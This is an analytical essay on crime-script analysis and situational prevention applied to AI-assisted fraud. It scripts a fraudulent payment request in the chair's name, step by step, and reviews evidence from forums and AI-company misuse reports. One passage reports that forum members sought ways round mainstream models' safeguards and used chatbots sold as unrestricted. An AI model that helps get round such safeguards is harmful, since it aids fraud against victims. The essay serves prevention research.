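# Crime scripts and situational prevention against AI-assisted crime

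## Crimes as sequences of steps, and prevention by removing opportunity

A crime script is a step-by-step account of how offenders carry out one specific kind of crime, from preparation to aftermath. Criminologists write these scripts to find ways to interrupt the crime. Each step needs something, such as a tool, a place, an accomplice or a victim who cooperates, and removing it may stop the crime without anyone having to find the offender. Situational prevention reduces crime in this way, by changing the settings and tools it depends on rather than the people who commit it.

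Researchers developed both ideas while studying car theft, burglary and vandalism. Offenders now also use artificial intelligence, for instance to write to victims or imitate a voice. The AI model supplies only some of the steps in such a crime. Building models that refuse to help is the obvious way to address those steps, and a script helps to examine the others.

### Where the script came from

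Derek Cornish, a criminologist at the London School of Economics, borrowed the word "script" from cognitive science. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson were working on computer simulations of how people understand text, which is difficult because stories leave most things out. Bower et al. (1979) give the example of a man who goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The story doesn't mention a menu, a waiter or eating, but readers fill them in. Schank and Abelson proposed that people remember a standard sequence for such occasions (enter, wait for a seat, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave), along with the roles and props involved.

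Cornish came to the idea of scripts through a police study of "ringing", in which thieves steal cars, disguise them and sell them on, often abroad. "Crimes as Scripts", published in Zahm and Cromwell's (1994) *Proceedings of the International Seminar on Environmental Criminology and Crime Analysis*, describes how an experienced London officer surveyed stolen-car squads around the country and got disappointingly similar answers. The questionnaire itself interested Cornish because the officer had written it by setting out the crime in order, from theft through concealment, disguise and marketing to disposal. The officer had gone into most detail on the stages useful to detectives, such as disguise.

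Cornish set out the method in his 1994 chapter, *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He argued that people who design preventive measures also worked from fragments and concentrated on a few promising moments, such as the choice of target. To correct this, he adapted a nine-scene "universal script" from later work by Abelson and John Leddo. An analyst has to fill in each scene or admit to not knowing what happens there.

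The scenes have clumsy names that are easier to understand with an example. Cornish's is joyriding, here by a thief who wants a fast car from a car park. The table takes its actions and mishaps from Cornish, and its measures from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, a guide for police analysts that uses a simplified version of his script.

| Scene | What the thief does | How it can go wrong | Matching measure |
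|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gathers tools | Forgets one | Controls on sales of equipment such as duplicate keys |
| Entry | Enters the car park | The car park is closed | Barriers, attendants, few entrances |
| Precondition | Loiters unobtrusively | Security staff notice | CCTV, regular patrols |
| Instrumental precondition | Selects a vehicle | No suitable model is there | Visible protection on tempting vehicles |
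| Instrumental initiation | Approaches it | The driver returns | CCTV, clearer views across the car park |
| Instrumental actualization | Breaks in | The vehicle is impregnable | Alarm that alerts security |
| Doing | Takes the vehicle | The vehicle will not move | Immobiliser |
| Postcondition | Reverses out of the bay | Hits a wall | None listed |
| Exit | Leaves the car park | The gates are shut for the night | Attendants, exit barriers |

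The guide treats the approach, the break-in and the taking as one stage, so the split of measures across those three rows is approximate. It also adds an aftermath, in which the joyrider drives around, abandons the car on wasteland and perhaps burns it. Measures for the aftermath include vehicle tracking and a watch on known dumping sites.

The act that the law calls theft is only a small part of this table. Shopkeepers, car-park operators, car makers and police are responsible for different measures, and none of them has to know who the thief is. The mishap column shows where the crime can already go wrong, which is why Cornish wanted researchers to ask offenders about failed and abandoned attempts.

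He insisted that a script should cover one narrow variety of a crime, which he called a "track". Another of his joyriding tracks, built from Home Office interviews with car thieves, covers people who just want transport. They pass over cars with alarms and pick an older Ford Cortina. Fitting immobilisers to new performance cars would not stop them, and a general script for "car theft" would hide this difference.

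### Many routes through the same crime

A restaurant script works because the waiter and customer both know it. The victim of a crime usually does not know there is a script, so the offender has to get the victim's cooperation by force or deception. Cornish concluded that crime scripts are full of contingencies, and that experienced offenders learn a range of detours to use when someone does not play their part. This creates more opportunities to make a crime fail, but it also means that experienced offenders have more practised ways around each failure.

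Cornish illustrated the detours with a model he called the script permutator. It represents ringing as five cubes on an axle, one for each stage, with each face of a cube showing a different method of completing that stage. With two methods per stage, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 routes from theft to sale. Cornish expected more than two methods in practice, but he also compared the model to a slot machine, in which most combinations do not pay out.

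His arithmetic can be extended. Removing one of the two methods at one stage leaves 16 routes, while removing both leaves none. So a measure that takes away one tool among several may achieve little, because offenders switch to another tool or supplier for the same step, which is called substitution. A measure can be much more effective at a bottleneck, a step where few suppliers or limited capacity leave the offender with few alternatives.

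Some criminologists who use crime scripts also question them. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, found the foundation that Cornish took from cognitive science rather unclear, and too narrow for the research now based on it. Cornish himself offered the script as a metaphor, not a mechanism in the offender's head. That seems good enough for prevention, as long as offenders actually take the steps the script lists. Computer-security specialists use a similar model, the cyber kill chain, which divides a network intrusion into stages.

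### Effort, risk and reward

Situational prevention relies on two theories to explain why a barrier at one step of a crime should deter an offender. The College of Policing's *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime* summarises both. Routine activities theory holds that a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet in the absence of a capable guardian, such as a security guard or a lock. Rational choice theory holds that offenders choose whether and how to commit a crime, seeking the most reward for the least risk. Offenders also weigh effort. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, treat effort, risk and reward as the default cues that an already willing offender looks for in a situation.

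Ronald Clarke, the co-author, had classified preventive measures into 16 techniques by 1997. The 2003 paper raised the number to 25, in five groups of five. The techniques below follow the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and the online examples come from *Computer science*, Hartel and Junger's 2019 chapter in a handbook of crime science.

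| Group | Techniques | Online example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets; control access; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Passwords that are harder to guess |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | An operator who monitors the network for intruders |
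| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Encrypted data, which a thief finds harder to sell |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Rapid repair of defaced websites |
| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | An acceptable-use policy |

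Situational prevention does not transfer perfectly from car parks to computers. Hartel and Junger compared seven earlier reviews that had attempted this and listed the security measures that came up most often. Only one of these, prompt software patching, fell in the "provocations" group, on the grounds that hackers copy one another's exploits.

Some measures are also less effective online. Caller ID cut the number of nuisance telephone calls. Researchers have proposed two equivalents for the internet, but offenders prefer to work from hijacked computers, so the trace ends at another victim's machine. In another case, offenders could use a large internet provider's blocking system to find out which sites it blocked, and then take evasive action. Hartel and Junger conclude from that case that nobody can install an online measure and then forget about it.

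### The objection that this ignores why people offend

Critics have long complained that situational prevention does nothing about the root causes of crime, such as poverty, upbringing and addiction. Some add that its locks and cameras threaten civil liberties.

Cornish and Clarke answer the complaint that situational prevention neglects the causes of crime by separating two decisions. First, a person becomes ready to commit some kind of crime because of their needs, history and way of life. Later, in a particular place, they decide whether to go ahead. Situational prevention is meant to explain only the second decision, and it leaves the question of why people become offenders to other theories.

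This is a fair reply, but it limits the approach. Starting from willing offenders helps identify ways to obstruct them, but it is much less useful for estimating how many new people a cheap and capable tool might tempt into crime.

The psychologist Richard Wortley objected that the setting can create the motive. He had noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment provoked violence in prisons and pubs, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* and the pages after it recount. Cornish and Clarke thought that this applied to a limited range of crimes and places, but they added the "provocations" group in response. The assumption that offenders calculate is reasonable for a gang that lives off fraudulent payment requests, but less so for someone who acts in a rage, even if revenge counts as a reward.

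Situational prevention may also not need rational choice theory at all. Tilley (2017) points out that criminologists added the theory afterwards to underpin methods they already had. *Beccaria and Situational Crime Prevention*, a comparison with the eighteenth-century penal reformer, goes further and argues that many of the measures would work without any choice on the offender's part. An immobiliser, for example, keeps the car in place whatever the thief believes about it. The same article finds that the mechanism behind some of the 25 techniques is unclear. This matters more than whether the practice needs the theory, because it is hard to predict whether a measure will work in a new setting without knowing why it worked in the old one.

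### Refusals, and the question to test

A refusal policy relies on the AI model, or a filter around it, to decline harmful requests. The developer trains the model to recognise and refuse them, or runs a separate program that checks what users type and what the model answers. Either way, the decision depends mainly on what the request reveals.

An AI model's refusal to help with a crime fits under "control tools and weapons" in Cornish and Clarke's table, alongside the rule against selling spray paint to juveniles. A shop assistant can ask for proof of age. A model has less information when someone requests a polite letter asking a customer to pay an invoice, because an honest bookkeeper and a fraudster may type the same words.

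So a refusal is itself a situational measure. It acts at one intervention point, a step in the script where someone could block, slow or detect the crime. Other intervention points include the account the offender uses to reach the model, the message to the victim, the payment and the withdrawal of the money. For a given AI-assisted crime, does scripting reveal points that prevent more harm than refusals do, while burdening legitimate users less?

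Showing that situational prevention works better than model refusals requires naming a crime and the step at which a measure would apply. The measure would have to prevent more loss, or spare more victims, than refusals do, even after offenders have had time to adapt, including by displacement, the movement of crime to another target, place, time or method. It would also have to harm honest people less, through delayed payments, closed accounts or surveillance, than models do by wrongly refusing them. The crime script must also have contributed to the benefit. If banks would have delayed the suspicious payment anyway, the benefit of the delay can't be credited to the script.

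Measures at other steps of a crime may be no better than having the model refuse to help. Offenders might get around them as easily as they get around refusals, or the measures might work only by placing a heavy burden on everyone else. The model's help might also be the one thing the offender cannot find elsewhere, in which case refusal already blocks the crucial step and the crime script only confirms this. The answer may well differ from one crime to the next, and it remains open where nobody has measured the effect of either kind of measure.

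## Writing the script of an AI-assisted crime

Cornish gave analysts nine scenes to fill in, but little guidance on how to fill them. In *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method*, Dehghanniri and Borrion tried to work out how people write crime scripts in practice. They found 473 studies that used the term or cited Cornish's 1994 chapter, but only 83 gave any detail about the process. From these they identified eight stages: define the problem, decide what information the script needs, choose sources, check and improve the data, extract the information, choose a format, organise the material, and evaluate the result. Analysts can skip or repeat stages. If offenders use AI, the analyst also has to mark what AI does at each step of the script.

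In April 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, described a real example of a fraudulent payment request to a small organisation. The treasurer of a volunteer-run community association got an email that appeared to come from the chair, asking for a bank transfer. The treasurer asked for the recipient's details and promptly got a reply. The names were right and the sum was in line with the association's usual spending, but the reason was vague and the tone slightly off. The treasurer phoned the chair, who knew nothing about the request.

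### One crime and one purpose

"Fraud" is too broad to script. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, a review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, found that scripts for different internet frauds shared three elements: communicating with the victim, recruiting helpers, and using money mules, whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money. A measure against mules might therefore hinder several frauds at once. But "communicating with the victim" is too general to act on without knowing who writes to whom and through which channel.

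Cornish's narrow "tracks" are the most specific of five levels of detail. Madarie, Klerks and Snaphaan (2024) explain how each level nests inside a more general one in *De fundamenten van crime scripting*, a chapter in a Dutch handbook. In this case, fraud contains impersonation fraud, which contains business email compromise, in which an offender poses as a trusted person by email to get someone to send money. The track is a request in the chair's name to the treasurer of a small association. This track probably offers the best leads for prevention, but they may not apply to a company with a finance department and purchase orders.

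The analyst should also decide what the script is for, because its purpose affects what goes into it. In *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis at University College London, volunteers scripted a filmed theft of a bank card and its PIN. One group had a purpose connected with cash machines, another had one connected with CCTV, and a third served as a control. People who knew the purpose tended to pick details they thought relevant to it and ignore others. So an analyst who wants to know where a model should refuse will probably concentrate on the prompts, while a bank's analyst will probably concentrate on the transfers. To compare measures at the model with measures at the bank, the script has to cover both parts of the crime in similar detail.

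### Sources and their gaps

Most of the studies that Dehghanniri and Borrion reviewed relied on secondary data, such as court records and offenders' testimony in police reports. Court files can be very detailed, but they only cover offenders who were caught and charged. Some crimes may have no such files.

In *Understanding eWhoring*, Hutchings and Pastrana (2019) wrote a crime script for a fraud that offenders call eWhoring. The offender uses another person's pictures to pose as a partner in online sexual encounters, and charges the victim for images or chat. The researchers found no prosecutions. They suggest that victims may not realise what happened or may be too embarrassed to report it, and that police rarely prioritise small losses.

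They turned instead to Hackforums, an online forum with more than 41 million posts, where offenders teach one another. They searched thread titles for words such as "guide" and used a classifier to remove threads that asked for a tutorial rather than offering one. This left 297 threads, with 6,519 posts by 2,401 members. One researcher coded the posts and sorted the actions into Cornish's nine scenes, noting alternative tracks and what offenders found difficult in each scene.

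The difficulties offenders face are useful for prevention. For example, offenders complained about overused pictures because customers could find them with a reverse image search and websites blocked them. Finding fresh pictures was therefore a possible bottleneck in 2019. Image generators may have removed it since, so anyone who reuses this script should check that scene again.

Forum posts can be unreliable and incomplete. Some members posted tutorials to gain reputation points, some copied them from elsewhere, and others complained that the advice was false. Members also seemed to keep the most profitable methods to themselves. A script based on such material may describe beginners better than professionals. Using a single coder avoids disagreements between coders, but nobody else is likely to notice a misreading.

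Victims' accounts cover a different part of the crime. Lwin Tun and Birks (2023), in *Supporting crime script analyses of scams with natural language processing*, worked with a public collection of stories from scam victims in Singapore. They used two measures of textual similarity to find stories about the same kind of scam. Then they looked for each story's key terms with a standard score, TF-IDF, which in its usual form is

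score = (frequency of the term in the story) × log(*N*/*n*),

where *N* is the number of stories and *n* the number that contain the term. A word that appears in every story scores zero, because log 1 = 0, while a word that is frequent in a few stories scores highly. The researchers used the key terms to work out the order of events, and showed in a case study that several similar reports could be combined into a likely sequence.

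Combining victims' reports can correct one person's faulty memory, but it can't supply what none of them saw, such as how the offender chose the treasurers or where the money went. Victims' accounts are more useful for scripting the victim's side of the crime, as *The prevention of online romance scams using a crime script analysis* (2025) does.

Incident reports are quicker to obtain, but they often mix observation with inference. The April report by Cisco Talos describes the emails and the phone call but gives no direct evidence that the offender used AI. The inference that AI was used rests on the size of the target, since researching a small association by hand would hardly have been worth the money. That is plausible, but an offender who had already broken into the chair's mailbox would not have needed much research.

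The attempt also came to light because the tone was wrong. Requests that get the tone right are less likely to be reported, at least until someone notices the money is missing. A script built only from detected attempts will therefore overestimate how often an alert treasurer stops the crime, and this bias will get worse as AI gets better at imitating people.

The usual remedy is to combine sources. Madarie and colleagues cite a ransomware study that supplemented court documents with expert interviews. They also distinguish between potential scripts (how offenders could commit a crime), planned scripts, and performed scripts (what offenders have done). It is easy to write a potential script for a new technology and then treat it as a performed one. Marking each step as observed or assumed helps prevent this.

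### Steps, people, tools and routes

For each step, the analyst lists who takes part, what tools they use, and where and when it happens. The tools can be legal. Madarie and colleagues also count knowledge and skills as tools. It also helps to note what must be in place beforehand, what makes the step easy or profitable, and who has the power to enforce any rules.

The analyst decides how finely to divide the crime. *An introduction to crime script analysis* (2022), a guide to scripting online crime, uses three phases: precursors, commission, and resolution or departure. Ekblom and Gill found that fitting actions into the nine scenes took more work than analysing them, but they warned that merging stages can hide intervention points.

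The next step is to add the alternative routes. As Cornish's permutator showed, these multiply quickly, so a sensible rule is to list two routes separately only when they need different measures. In the payment fraud, the offender can write from an address that resembles the chair's or from the chair's own hijacked account. Checking the sender's address can expose the imitation but not the hijacked account.

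Ekblom and Gill's main complaint about scripts was that the word had come to mean a routine stored in the offender's head, what the offender does on a particular day, or an analyst's account of either. Criminologists had also borrowed the theory for a different purpose. Abelson was interested in how people get through familiar situations without thinking, whereas criminologists look for the moments when an offender has to decide.

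They fixed this by defining a script as an abstract description of a structured sequence of behaviour. An "empirical" script describes what regularly happens, and an "explanatory" script adds the goals and causes behind it. They also distinguished competence (what a person can do) from performance (what the person does on a given occasion).

Ekblom and Gill mention ready-made tools that let people with no programming skill produce computer viruses, and a language model can supply competence in much the same way. A model that writes fluent Dutch gives a new ability to an offender who knows no Dutch, but mostly saves time for an offender who is Dutch. Taking the model away might stop the first offender but would only slow the second.

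Ekblom and Gill also described "script clashes", in which an offender's script meets that of someone trying to prevent the crime. In fraud, one person's script can even contain another's. The treasurer was following an ordinary routine of request, question, answer and transfer, and the offender supplied the chair's lines, which did not include the phone call. An association can exploit this by routinely calling a known number about every unexpected payment, whether or not anyone is suspicious. Ekblom and Gill admit that many of their ideas may not help practitioners immediately, but these two seem usable already.

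### Checking the draft

Two analysts with the same evidence can produce quite different scripts. In another of Dehghanniri's experiments, volunteers watched footage of an armed robbery in a shop and wrote 21 scripts, which together contained 40 types of step. All the scripts at least touched on the main stages of the crime, but they varied greatly in completeness.

*Crime scripting* (2021), a systematic review by Dehghanniri and Borrion, covered more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018. Yet none of the reviewed studies explicitly evaluated its own script, which is a serious weakness in a popular method.

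Borrion has proposed quality criteria for crime scripts, which Madarie and colleagues summarise. Among other things, a script should show readers how the analyst made it, how each item relates to its purpose, and how likely it is that offenders really take a given step. Practitioners can test some of this. For the payment request, they might include a treasurer, a bank's fraud investigator, someone who runs an email service and someone who handles abuse at an AI company. They should each write down what is missing before they discuss the draft, or the first confident speaker may influence the others. Each could also be asked for a case that does not fit the script.

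Sometimes there will be many cases of an AI-assisted crime to base a script on. In *Beyond the data set*, Henriksen and Keatley (2026) examined the limits of crime scripts using 48 closed cases of child abduction and homicide, which seldom follow a clear statistical pattern. Fraud that people repeat for a living should be more regular, although the script will need revising as methods change.

### Marking where AI comes in

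Once the draft script has been checked, the analyst can mark AI as absent, helpful or necessary at each step. To tell "helpful" from "necessary", the analyst can ask whether the offender could complete the step without AI and still find the crime worthwhile despite any added effort, risk or expense.

The effort required matters because offenders committed this fraud long before language models existed. In August 2026, Cisco Talos argued that the time needed for research had mostly limited business email compromise to larger businesses, and that automation makes it practical to seek smaller sums from many more victims. If so, offenders may need AI to make a thousand requests, even if it only helps them make one.

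The kind of system determines who can intervene. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can inspect requests, refuse them and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so the developer has no account to close. A criminal service sells access to a model for illegal use. Its seller needs customers, payments and servers, which police and payment companies can target. The analyst often will not know which kind the offender used, and should record that instead of guessing.

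Last, the analyst names the people or organisations that could act at each step and notes what each can see. An AI provider may see a draft email without learning whether anyone sent it. The bank sees a transfer that the treasurer authorised, but not the email that prompted it.

### The payment request, step by step

The August script by Cisco Talos covers research in steps 1 to 4, the tailored message in step 5, delivery in step 6 and the victim's response in step 7. The table below divides the crime differently and continues to cash-out, where the offender turns the stolen money into funds they can spend.

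| Step | What the offender does | Another route | AI | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a target | Looks for small organisations that name their officers publicly | Picks one they already know | Helpful for one target, perhaps necessary for hundreds | AI provider, if the model is hosted |
| 2. Study it | Finds out who requests payments, who makes them and how large they usually are | Reads a hijacked mailbox | Helpful | The association; email provider; AI provider, if hosted |
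| 3. Get a sending account | Registers an address like the chair's | Hijacks the chair's account | Mostly absent | Email provider; seller of internet domains |
| 4. Get a receiving account | Recruits a money mule | Hijacks someone's bank account | Helpful for recruiting, but does not supply the account | Banks; police |
| 5. Write the request | Gives a plausible reason and sum in the chair's tone | Reuses an old message | Helpful | AI provider, if hosted |
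| 6. Deliver it | Sends the email | Uses another messaging channel | Mostly absent | Email or messaging provider |
| 7. Answer questions | Sends the recipient's details | Makes excuses for not taking a call | Helpful | Treasurer; the real chair |
| 8. Obtain the payment | Waits for the treasurer to pay | Presses for urgent payment | Absent | Treasurer; a second signatory; the association's bank |
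| 9. Move the money | Passes it quickly through several accounts | Splits it between mules | Absent | Receiving banks |
| 10. Cash out | Withdraws cash | Buys cryptocurrency or goods | Absent | Banks; currency exchanges; sellers |

The April attempt provides direct evidence only for steps 5 to 7. Step 9 follows Cisco Talos's general account of what happens after a successful fraud, and much of the rest is assumption. The AI column is a judgement about what each step requires, not a record of what offenders have used. The kind of AI system is unknown at every step.

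Even so, writing out the steps draws attention to the receiving account, which is easy to miss. When the treasurer asked where to send the money, the answer came promptly, so the offender probably set up the account in advance as part of the preparation. A bank that closes such an account early could stop the fraud before the treasurer pays. Whether these accounts are a bottleneck depends on how many are available and how much money, time and effort an offender needs to replace one.

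A refusal could affect the steps where AI helps, mainly 1, 2, 5 and 7. Cisco Talos, however, considers delivery the most effective point to disrupt. It recommends that email providers limit or block accounts that behave unusually or send a lot of mail. For the research steps, it proposes creating fictitious organisations with a public presence that an offender's AI agents would find. Any payment request sent to one of them would expose the sender, and providers could then block that sender. Cisco Talos also thinks AI companies might be able to detect repeated research and message-writing, but it concedes that malicious prompts are hard to tell from ordinary business requests. For victims, it suggests greater awareness, verifying purchase orders and waiting before paying.

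Cisco Talos gives reasons for focusing on delivery but no figures for messages blocked, losses prevented or legitimate emails stopped by mistake, and its parent company sells email security. The argument is reasonable for an offender who writes to hundreds of associations from a few accounts. It is much weaker for a single message from the chair's own hijacked account, because there is no unusual volume to detect. A phone call stopped the April attempt after the message had been delivered.

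### After the victim pays

The advice from Cisco Talos stops at the victim, although its introduction mentions that the scammer then hurries to launder the money. Other models of fraud have a similar gap. The six-stage model used by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has no separate cash-out stage. If a script ends when the victim pays, nobody will look for measures at steps 9 and 10, where a bank might still be able to freeze the money.

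Security specialists' models have had the same trouble, because they began with break-ins to computer networks. The cyber kill chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Cisco Talos calls this sequence too rigid for many attacks. The sequence fits the payment request badly because an email from a lookalike address installs nothing, and everything from the treasurer's reply to the cash-out would have to go under "actions on objectives".

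ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE, is more flexible. It groups intruders' methods, called techniques, by their purposes, called tactics. A companion format, Attack Flow, links techniques into a diagram with branches and loops. Cisco Talos finds these diagrams comprehensive but daunting for non-technical readers, and recommends using crime scripts alongside them as a plainer description. A volunteer treasurer could follow the table above without training.

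ATT&CK also lacked much of what happens in fraud. When MITRE (2026) launched its Fight Fraud Framework (F3) in April, it listed preparing accounts, manipulating transactions and extracting value as missing behaviours. F3 has seven tactics, two of them new. "Positioning" covers preparations an offender makes after getting into a system, such as changing account settings. "Monetization" covers turning stolen assets into usable funds, which includes steps 9 and 10.

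F3 is still not a script, since Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)*, state that its tactics are not phases and that an incident need not include all of them. The first release covers fraud as banks experience it, and includes a technique only if the institution can see its effects. Techniques must also describe the offender's behaviour, so F3 can include the mule account but not the treasurer's phone call.

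The two approaches could be combined fairly easily, although Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) found in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that the two fields had largely worked separately. An analyst could add F3's codes to the relevant steps of a script. Banks could then search their incident records for those steps and replace some of the script's assumptions with evidence.

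## The steps at which offenders have been seen using AI

To replace the judgements in the payment-request script's AI column with evidence, an analyst needs to know at which steps offenders use AI and whether it gives them something they were short of. For example, a fraudster who could already write a good email gains little from using a model to write one.

No single source covers the whole crime. Police count what victims report, forums show what offenders choose to talk about, and an AI company sees only how people use its own products. Researchers can test what a model can do, but those tests don't show whether offenders use it that way.

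### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the latest official American figures, which cover complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses totalled $20.9 billion in 2025. The FBI labelled 22,364 of about a million complaints "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million of the losses. It had not used that label in the two previous years, so there is no trend to measure yet.

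| Crime type | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share of losses | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | 22,364 |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | 135 |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | 574 |
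| Romance and similar confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 626 |

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It misses victims who never suspected AI and includes those who wrongly suspected it. It presumably also covers people who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme whose organisers never used AI. The true total could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million. The breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

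The FBI compares the $632 million with the total for investment fraud and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most of those frauds involved no AI.

The figures are even less informative about the payment request. A treasurer may notice something odd about a voice on the phone, but can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a competent email. Even voices are uncertain evidence. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes cases in which people claimed to have heard a relative screaming or asking for help, but AI-manipulated audio was only suspected, not established.

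*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyses 167 documented frauds from around the world between 2019 and 2025 that involved AI or deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video). Cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became widely available. Victims were increasingly individuals rather than companies. Losses were concentrated among companies at first but later spread to individuals too.

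The rise is probably real, but 167 cases in seven years are too few and too unrepresentative to show how large it is. A case enters such a collection when somebody recognises the AI and thinks the story worth recording, and both became more likely after ChatGPT became well known. The same problem affects the study's suggestion that regulation reduced exposure in China, since fewer documented cases could mean less fraud or less reporting. The counts also give little information about which step of each fraud the AI performed.

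### What offenders tell one another

Offenders' own discussions give more detail about the steps. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain-language instructions). They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

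Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model selected the rest as being about vibe coding. About a fifth of the model's selection was irrelevant. The selection alone would have been misleading, because it lacked uses of AI that were far more common and appeared in the other two samples. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

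The study's title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do the work of a whole criminal gang, and one person can run them all. In "vibercrime", chatbots help with coding and administration and may let in more beginners, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. The researchers found traces of both, in much more mundane forms.

The researchers saw little disruption on the technical side. Members mostly used models in place of search engines and cheat sheets, for ordinary programming and often for legal jobs or hobbies. This saved time for people who could already program. Beginners benefited little because they could not tell why the code failed when it did, and they could already buy or copy ready-made scripts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. A lack of programming skill had not been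 limiting most of these offenders, so easier access to code did not change much.

Chatbots sold to criminals as free of safeguards attracted a lot of excitement but few reports of success. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions.

Offenders took up AI in schemes that earn little per attempt and so need very high volume. They used it to fill websites that exist only to collect advertising money, run social media bots and produce ebooks, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. They had automated much of this before language models arrived, and they still had to edit heavily by hand to avoid detection by the platforms.

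In eWhoring, the fraud that Hutchings and Pastrana scripted, members used AI to talk to more people at once or to make a few conversations more convincing. One described replying with a cloned voice and occasionally faking a live video call. But members complained that customers had become wary of automated chat, and one advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that fact and charge more.

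Hughes and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot can turn a newcomer into a cybercriminal by supplying instructions. New members want company and an identity as much as knowledge, and many resent AI-written posts because they came to the forum to talk to people. The long threads about criminal chatbots were partly a shared pastime. If this is right, a model that refuses to teach hacking withholds only part of what a beginner is looking for. However, the argument is based on observing people who chose to join a forum, and someone who learned alone from a chatbot would have no reason to join one.

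Refusals are still useful. Members complained that from late 2024 ways round the safeguards of mainstream models became hard to find and usually stopped working within days. The researchers concluded that safeguards added enough friction to hinder large-scale use.

The researchers later extended the data to July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. From January, many members began using Anthropic's model Claude for programming, as the software industry was doing, but they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Members mostly used agents to do tedious administrative work and run bots. In the data up to 2025, the researchers found almost no discussion of using agents for the logistics of crime and no market for AI services that help with cashing out.

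Anyone can join these forums, so evidence from them covers small operators better than organised groups. The researchers argue that a breakthrough would have produced guides and tools for sale. This argument is reasonable for something an offender can sell, but weaker for a method that earns the most when nobody else knows it, and Hutchings and Pastrana had found that members seemed to keep such methods to themselves. Talk of using deepfakes in commercial fraud was largely speculation, and the researchers think this kind of fraud is carried out by groups that are more professional. Their findings are therefore not enough to determine how much AI helps someone who sends false payment requests to organisations.

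### What AI companies see their users do

Organised groups do appear in AI companies' records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media adverts that led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where human operators and automated replies kept it going. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victim to pay for a series of tasks. Finally, the scammers invented fees to extract a large payment and then blocked the victim.

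The network also used ChatGPT to run its business, including to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analyse the accounts and write daily reports. These reports included the scammers' estimates of how much more each victim could pay. In another case in the same report, scammers posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims. They used AI to generate fake membership cards for lawyers, but they most often asked it to translate.

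Scam networks have been seen using AI at fairly similar steps. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) lists scripts, impersonation and translation among the uses by networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which combined romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation frauds. Its members used AI to translate conversations, forge documents and keep records of workers' debts and fines. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that the members' prompts alone had not been enough to expose the network.

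Anthropic's cases cover some other steps. Anthropic (2025) lists fraud cases involving a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card details, a service selling synthetic identities, and an offender who used AI to profile victims from data stolen by malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps. It also describes individuals carrying out computer intrusions that until recently would have needed a skilled team. This is hard to reconcile with the forum study's finding of little technical disruption, although such intrusions follow a different script.

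AI companies' records of what people typed are better evidence of use than forum talk. But each company sees only its own users, catches only some offenders and publishes only some of those cases. Anthropic says it selected notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Offenders who run an open-weight model on their own computers will not appear in these records.

The companies also cannot follow a crime once it moves off their service. OpenAI thinks the dating network may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it based this estimate on the scammers' own messages and could not verify it.

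Offenders' use of AI can also go unnoticed when their requests look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that a meaningful share of threat activity consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or creating a website. Help with writing a false payment request would be especially easy to miss.

### What offenders were short of

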